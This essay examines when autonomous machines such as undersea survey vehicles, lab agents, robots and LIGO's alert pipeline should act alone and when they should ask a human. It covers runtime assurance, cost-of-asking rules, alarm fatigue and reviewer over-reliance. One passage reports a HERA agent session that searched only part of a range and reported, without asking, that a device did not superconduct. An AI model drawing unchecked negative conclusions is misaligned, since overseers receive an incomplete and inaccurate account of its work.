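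A system may be unable to check an outside claim about its own sensors. Suppose a technician reports that the calibration bath for an underwater vehicle's thermometers was 2 °C off. Comparing the thermometers with each other cannot test the report, because they shared the bath, but measuring the speed of sound can, because it depends on temperature. If the vehicle cannot measure that, accepting only its own evidence would preserve the error for the whole mission, while accepting any such message would let a stranger recalibrate the instruments. The vehicle can still mark its temperatures as disputed and save the raw values, so they can be corrected after someone on the ship has checked the bath.

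## Stopping and asking a human

A survey vehicle that has marked its temperatures as disputed can usually carry on. The dispute becomes urgent when the next action would be safe under one explanation of the data and dangerous under another. The vehicle could then stop and ask someone on the ship. But every question takes time, and people who receive too many stop reading them carefully.

### Listing what the design takes for granted

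Engineers judge a machine safe only under certain conditions. Safety engineers call this range of conditions the operational design domain, and Hodge and colleagues point out that many safety assumptions rest on it. They recommend monitoring those assumptions while the machine runs. They also want a plan for alerts that covers the immediate action, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the problem. For the survey vehicle, the list might begin like this:

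| Design assumption | Check during the dive | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Water touching the hull stays below 30 °C | Outside thermometers | Climb |
| The vehicle knows its depth to within 5 m | Pressure reading against sonar height and the chart | Steer by sonar |
| The current is weaker than 0.5 m/s | Speed over the sea floor against motor power | Turn back |
| The ship can hear the vehicle | Time since the last acknowledged message | Climb after 30 minutes of silence |
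| The thermometers fail independently | None | None |

The vehicle cannot test the last assumption on its own, but the row still belongs on the list so that operators don't treat agreement between thermometers as proof. A written list would also have given ispace something to recheck when it moved Hakuto-R's landing site, such as the assumption that a sudden large change in altitude meant a broken altimeter.

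Most of these checks raise an alarm only after an assumption has failed. To catch the problem earlier, the vehicle can simulate its next action in both the old model and the revised one. Suppose it is 20 m above the sea floor, its thermometers read 6.0 °C, and it plans to descend to 5 m for a water sample. Under the old model, the thermometers are wrong and the water stays at 4 °C throughout the descent. Under the revised model, there is a vent, so the water gets warmer towards the source and might pass 30 °C.

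The disagreement between the two models matters only when it changes which actions are safe. Hovering at 20 m is safe under both models, so the vehicle can continue without permission. The descent is safe under only one. Sampling at 15 m would be safe under both, so if a sample there could show which model is right, the vehicle should take it without asking. If vent chemicals would be too dilute at that height, the vehicle has to ask a human before making the descent.

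The submersible Alvin faced this danger in 1979, when it visited vents in the eastern Pacific that were far hotter than those at the Galápagos. The first temperature probe went off its scale and its plastic melted. Scientists later measured about 350 °C, well above the temperature at which Alvin's acrylic windows would soften, around 100 °C.

### Letting the revised model advise

Runtime assurance is meant to keep a machine safe even when nobody can fully verify the program that runs it. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known form, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. A complex controller normally runs the machine, backed up by a simpler one that performs less well but that engineers have verified will keep the machine within its limits. If the complex controller puts the machine at risk, a switch gives control to the simple one while it can still recover the machine.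 Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

The switching point has to allow for the time the simple controller needs to stop the vehicle. Suppose a survey vehicle must stay at least 1 m above the sea floor. It descends at 0.5 m/s and takes up to 4 seconds to stop, so it may descend another 2 m after the switch. Its sonar may also be wrong by 1 m. The simple controller should therefore take over at 4 m. Above that height, the revised model can suggest any route, but it cannot change the limit.

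The temperature limit is harder to protect this way. The switching point depends on how quickly the water warms as the vehicle descends, and the two models disagree about that rate. Engineers could assume the worst case, but the vehicle would then have to avoid every warm patch, including the ones it was sent to study. The simple controller can guarantee the height limit and leave the decision about the descent to a person.

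The guarantee also depends on the simple controller's sensors. A backup controller on the Schiaparelli lander would have calculated the same below-ground altitude if it had used the same false orientation as the main software. The simple controller needs at least one measurement that the complex controller's faults cannot corrupt.

The US Air Force's F-16 has a similar system, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. The aircraft continuously predicts the path of an automatic pull-up and compares it with a terrain map. It takes over only when the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, then gives control back. The designers made it wait that long because pilots would have switched off a system that interfered with normal flying.

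### When a question is worth its cost

A system should ask when the loss it expects from acting alone is larger than the cost of asking:

$$p \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{ask}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the planned action is a mistake, $C_{\text{error}}$ is the loss the mistake would cause, and $C_{\text{ask}}$ covers the wait for an answer and the time a person spends answering.

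After the second thermometer and the return visit, the earlier calculation gave a 58% probability of a vent and a 42% probability of a thermometer fault. Suppose that asking a question takes half an hour of ship time, that losing the vehicle would be as bad as losing 500 hours, and that missing a vent would be as bad as losing 100. Suppose also that a vent would have a 5% chance of overheating the hull at 5 m. Descending then has a 0.58 × 0.05 = 2.9% chance of overheating the hull.

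| Planned action | Possible mistake | Probability | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a third pass at 20 m | No vent, and half an hour wasted | 42% | 0.5 h | 0.2 h |
| Descend to 5 m for a sample | A vent overheats the hull | 2.9% | 500 h | 14.5 h |
| Log a thermometer fault and move on | The survey misses a vent | 58% | 100 h | 58 h |

The vehicle should make the third pass without asking, but it should ask before doing either of the others. It should ask about the descent unless the risk is below 0.5/500, or 1 in 1,000.

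The last row is easy to overlook because designers tend to require permission for dangerous actions, and moving on is not dangerous. A vehicle that consults a human only about its own safety would dismiss discoveries without telling anyone.

The rule assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the geologist on the ship would wrongly approve a dangerous descent one time in five, asking prevents only four-fifths of the expected loss, or 11.6 hours, which is still far more than half an hour. But if the geologist knows nothing beyond what the vehicle has already calculated, the answer adds little and asking may not be worthwhile.

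A more serious weakness is that $p$ comes from the same models that may be wrong. The vehicle should therefore also ask a human when even its best explanation makes the data very improbable, since this trigger does not depend on $p$.

### Robots that learned when to ask

Robotics researchers have tried to provide statistical guarantees for rules about when to ask a human. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early and influential system for robots that plan with a language model. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, it should ask which one.

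KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps for a robot and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence, which may be badly calibrated. To correct for this, the team collects about 400 example situations with known right answers and records the model's confidence in each right answer. For a target of 85% success, it finds the cut-off that roughly 85% of those confidences exceed, adjusted slightly for the limited sample. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among the remaining options. This technique, conformal prediction, works however poor the model's confidences are, because a poor model leaves more options above the cut-off.

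In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which it only partly knew. Using KnowNo, it succeeded 74% of the time, against a target of 75%, but it asked for help in 92% of the trials. When it never asked, it succeeded 38% of the time.

The fifth option lets KnowNo allow for the possibility that the right answer isn't on the list, which the A-Lab's software could not do. However, the guarantee holds only if the person always answers correctly and, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, new situations resemble the calibration examples. It also holds only on average. If 1% of a vehicle's situations involve something nobody has seen before, the vehicle could get all of them wrong and still meet an 85% target. The guarantee therefore provides very little assurance in the cases that matter most to a scientific explorer.

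Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions or make the guarantee more useful. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) deals with overconfident models, which produce large sets and make a robot ask too often. Its method works out what the person wants separately from which actions would achieve it. This improved the model's confidences, so the robot asked less often.

*ENCP* (2026) shows how much extra questions help. A simulated agent that followed written directions through buildings succeeded in 71.2% of attempts without help. When it was unsure, it could ask a simulator that always gave the right move.

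| Ask rate | Success | Gain per extra point of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% | |
| 6.4% | 76.9% | 0.9 points |
| 32.3% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |
| 68.7% | 98.8% | 0.2 points |

The best ask rate in this table depends on how bad a mistake would be. *PACT* (2026) proposes a single score for robots that assist people, which divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. Applied loosely to these figures, the score would be highest at the 6.4% ask rate and lowest at 68.7%. That may suit a household robot, for which a mistake is little worse than a question. In the vehicle's example, losing the vehicle is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, so using this score would lead to far too few questions.

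KnowNo guarantees that the right plan is among the options, but not that the robot can carry it out. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold for asking by whether whole tasks succeed. The robot attempts a set of test tasks at each candidate threshold, and the team keeps a threshold only if it produces so few failures that the result is unlikely to be due to luck. For example, if the limit is a 10% failure rate and the team tries ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, it can keep only thresholds with at most 3 failures to be 90% sure that all of them meet the limit. Of these, it chooses the one that led to the fewest questions. This raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same approach without help, and the robots met the failure limit in most settings.

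With all these methods, the robot asks for help when it is unsure. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, also consider whether the person is likely to help. Their robot explores tunnels, and an operator can send it a new waypoint. It learned from 134 simulated missions to predict how much ground it would cover alone and how much after an intervention. In simulation and in a study with real operators, it explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts than a robot with fixed rules, such as asking when it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. It helped novice operators without making experts perform worse.

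### How LIGO sorts its alerts

LIGO and its partner detectors, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan, combine automatic decisions with human review on a large scale. *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage. Several search programs analyze the data continuously and give each candidate a false-alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce something as convincing. Software groups candidates that occur within a second of each other, estimates the source's position in the sky, and publishes an alert if the false-alarm rate is low enough.

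The alert goes out without human approval because the event may fade during a review. In 2017 the glow from a merger of two neutron stars peaked after a day or two and then faded quickly. Publishing at once and withdrawing mistakes later does less harm than waiting for approval.

In the second stage, software runs a fixed set of tests on the data for each candidate, including searches for glitches and comparisons with LIGO's witness channels. It labels most of the results as a pass, a data-quality issue or a test that failed to run. According to Glanzer and colleagues, the rapid response team on shift examines a candidate within about five minutes if any test reports an issue or fails to run. If every test passes, nobody needs to review the candidate at that stage.

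Volunteers from the collaboration later re-examine every candidate, regardless of its label. They take week-long shifts as validators, and 41 people served during the second and third parts of the 2023–2025 observing run. Validators have more evidence than the response team because some tests take hours. For each detector, the validator records that it was not observing, that its data were sound or that there was a problem. A separate team then removes glitches that overlap real signals, and a final reviewer checks the result.

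The response team's first look used to take longer, with a median of 35 minutes in the 2019–2020 observing run, according to *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Observing Runs* (2021). Álvarez-López and colleagues describe an alert from July 2023 that reported a probable merger of two black holes, with a false-alarm rate of about once in five months. GSpyNetTree, which classifies images of the data, gave a 97.8% probability that a common type of glitch was present at that moment. The collaboration withdrew the candidate about 40 minutes after the searches found it.

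#### Nine withdrawals out of 114

Between April 2024 and January 2025, the search programs sent out notices for 1,820 candidates, according to *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the collaboration's catalogue. Most were weak, and the threshold for notices allowed up to two false alarms a day. Of the 1,820 candidates, 114 passed a stricter threshold of one false alarm in 30 days, and the collaboration withdrew nine of those.

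Three of the nine came from searches that try to detect a merger before it happens, and the searches that use the full signal found no match for them. For each of the other six, only one search program had rated the signal significant. Data-quality tests were not the main reason for most of the withdrawals. Glanzer and colleagues report that scattered laser light influenced three of the nine, and that vibrations recorded by accelerometers influenced another. None of the nine reappeared when the collaboration searched the data again more carefully.

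Some doubtful alerts were never withdrawn. One candidate from April 2024 first had a false-alarm rate of less than once in 100,000 years, but the rate rose to about once in 35 days after the search program collected more background noise. Four other alerts that nobody withdrew also looked much weaker in the later analysis. The collaboration withdrew 8% of the 114 alerts, and adding these five brings the doubtful share to about 12%. Live searches have to assume that the noise will keep behaving as it has so far, which isn't always true of these detectors.

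#### One threshold for each test

*Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events* (Davis, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) compared the automatic tests with human judgement on 79 candidates from the 2019–2020 run. Counting each detector separately, the tests found 50 of the 52 problems that people had found, but they also raised false flags in 24% of the cases where the data were sound. Each candidate had data from up to three detectors, any of which could be falsely flagged, so the software passed only 41% of the candidates that had no problem.

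If people had reviewed only the flagged candidates, they would have overruled the software on 45% of them and skipped 24% of all candidates. The tests are good enough for deciding which candidates people should review, but not for withdrawing an alert.

In that comparison, every test used the same threshold, a 5% chance of raising a flag on ordinary noise. One test found 83% of the problems. GSpyNetTree found 37% and raised no false flags, while another test flagged good data more often than real problems. From April 2024, LIGO gave each test its own threshold, based on its record in the first part of the run. Glanzer and colleagues report that the tests together then caught more real problems and raised fewer false flags.

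Davis and colleagues would eventually like to automate the decisions too, but want the software to allow for new physics first. These tests might flag two overlapping signals, or a wave that violates general relativity, as a fault in the data. LIGO therefore requires strong evidence before declaring that a candidate is not a real signal.

### Laboratory agents with limited authority

A laboratory agent operates equipment, so it can do damage that a search program can't. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent choose measurements on a chemical analyser but gave it no direct connection to the instrument. People prepared 28 small reactions on a plate to compare oxidants for making an orange dye, and the agent decided which to measure next and interpreted the results.

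The agent can read data without permission, but a request to change the state of the laboratory must pass a series of checks. A researcher first approves limits for the whole campaign, including the method, the number of injections and the samples the agent may use, and separately switches on the agent's ability to act. After that, the agent needs no approval for individual measurements. It once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

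In 465 tool calls, the software refused or deferred 12 requests. Only one involved authority, when the agent tried to run a sample before the researcher had switched it on. The agent then posted the request in the project's shared workspace for the researcher. The other 11 were mainly about scheduling, such as requests for a sample already in the queue or for an instrument in use. The count shows that the checks worked in routine operation, but not how they would handle an agent determined to do something harmful. The researchers never used the emergency stop during the campaign. The checks also do not consider whether an experiment is chemically dangerous.

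A human caused the only breach of the procedure. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher decided to measure every sample, which required 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database, bypassing approval. People will work around an approval step that cannot handle an ordinary change of plan, which leaves a gap in the record of who approved what.

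The HERA agent measures quantum devices at very low temperatures and has a broader duty to stop (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, *HERA*, 2026). Its instructions list the operations that need the operator's consent and those it must never perform. The software blocks any setting outside the device's limits. If the agent has any concern about safety, it must stop, notify the operator and wait for permission to continue.

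In one session HERA stopped because a small current was leaking through the device's insulation and growing faster than the voltage that caused it. A fixed limit would have let the agent continue, since the voltage was within the approved range. HERA waited 11.4 hours before the operator ruled that the leakage was acceptable. The wait did no harm, because a cold device can sit in its refrigerator overnight.

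In a later test, HERA looked for superconductivity in a device known to have it. One session searched only part of the instrument's range and concluded, without asking for help, that the device did not superconduct. A system that stops only for safety would not have flagged this error. After a single message from the operator pointed out the unexplored part, HERA found the superconductivity. The team then added advice to cover the whole range before drawing any negative conclusion.

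### When the answer takes hours

Spacecraft far from Earth can't wait for human advice before responding to a serious fault. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a reply takes at least 6 minutes and sometimes more than 40. When a spacecraft's software detects a serious fault, it usually puts the craft into safe mode. The craft then stops its scientific work, turns off equipment it doesn't need, points its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth, and waits for instructions.

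NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto. Its main computer had overloaded while compressing data and storing new commands at the same time. Each exchange with Earth took about nine hours. Engineers had the probe back on its planned schedule by 7 July, but they lost some observations. If the fault had happened on the day of the flyby, the probe might have missed Pluto while it waited for instructions, because it could not slow down or turn back.

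Safe mode works only if the machine has a safe state to wait in. A cruising spacecraft has one, and so does HERA's refrigerator. A survey vehicle can climb and hover for as long as its battery lasts. A lander falling towards a planet has none. For landings and other critical manoeuvres, engineers often restrict safe mode so that the craft carries on despite a fault, a decision they have to make in advance. In the rule for asking, $C_{\text{ask}}$ is then as large as the loss of the mission, so the software must act on its best guess however uncertain it is.

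### What to put in the message

A person who has several minutes to decide needs the evidence presented so that they can disagree with the machine. The survey vehicle's message about the descent could contain the following.

| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision and time left | Whether to descend from 20 m to 5 m for a water sample. The battery allows 40 more minutes here. |
| Raw data | Readings from both thermometers, depth and motor activity, from ten minutes before the misfit until now |
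| Rival explanations | A vent (58%), a fault shared by the thermometers (42%), or something not listed |
| Tests done | The second thermometer agrees. The misfit disappeared when the vehicle left and came back when it returned. Sonar confirms the depth. |
| Tests proposed | A water sample at 5 m, which would probably show whether there is a vent. Under the vent model, the risk to the hull is 5%. |
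| If nobody answers | Stay at 20 m, take a sample there, save all the data and continue the survey |

The last row keeps the system from treating silence as approval. It should name an action that is safe under every explanation on the list and preserves as much evidence as possible.

The wording of a request may have to change with the reader. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) discusses an earlier method in which a robot chooses the request that a listener is most likely to act on correctly, adding detail when a short request would be ambiguous. It also cites evidence that novices and experienced users ask household robots different questions. On the ship, a geologist could judge the vent from a temperature map, while an engineer would want the thermometers' calibration records.

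### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have measured what happens when machines alert people too often. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues reported on a month of monitoring in intensive care units with 77 beds in total. The monitors produced 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 80 deaths linked to alarms between 2009 and mid-2012.

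False alarms also make people respond less well to the next alarm. In a study of automatic reminders to doctors, Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit. The rule for asking should therefore account for both the half-hour a question takes and the lower chance of a good answer to the next one.

The most direct remedy is to remove alarms that need no response. A Boston hospital cut audible heart-monitor alarms by 89%, partly by silencing warnings that nurses never needed to act on. Similarly, LIGO's stricter threshold gave its reviewers 114 candidates in 293 days, or one every two and a half days, while the looser one would have given them about six a day. The survey vehicle, which raises about 100 false alarms a day, should likewise report only misfits that last and that its own tests have failed to explain.

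### Reviewers who agree too easily

A reviewer who has time to read each message may still approve whatever the machine suggests. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to grade, along with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

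People can also stop looking for what the machine doesn't report. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched the instruments in a simple flight simulator. Students without an automatic aid noticed 97% of the events they were supposed to catch, while those with an aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report. LIGO's second review guards against this error by having validators also examine the candidates that the software passed.

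Explaining the machine's suggestion does not reliably prevent over-reliance, since people may find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with reasons. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that make people think before they see the suggestion, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. These reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them least. The vehicle's message could likewise show the raw data first and reveal its 58% only after the geologist has entered an estimate.

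An organisation can also test its reviewers with fake signals. Before LIGO had detected anything, a few of its members were allowed to add them to the data in secret. One appeared in September 2010, and the collaboration spent six months analysing it and drafted a paper. In March 2011 its leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake. Davis and colleagues trace the present checks on candidate signals to these exercises.

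If a reviewer approves 98% of the vehicle's requests, the vehicle may be right nearly every time, or the reviewer may have stopped checking. To find out which, the ship's crew could occasionally plant a request with a deliberate error, such as a depth that contradicts the sonar, and measure the share of these errors the reviewer catches, as long as approving a planted request has no effect on the vehicle.
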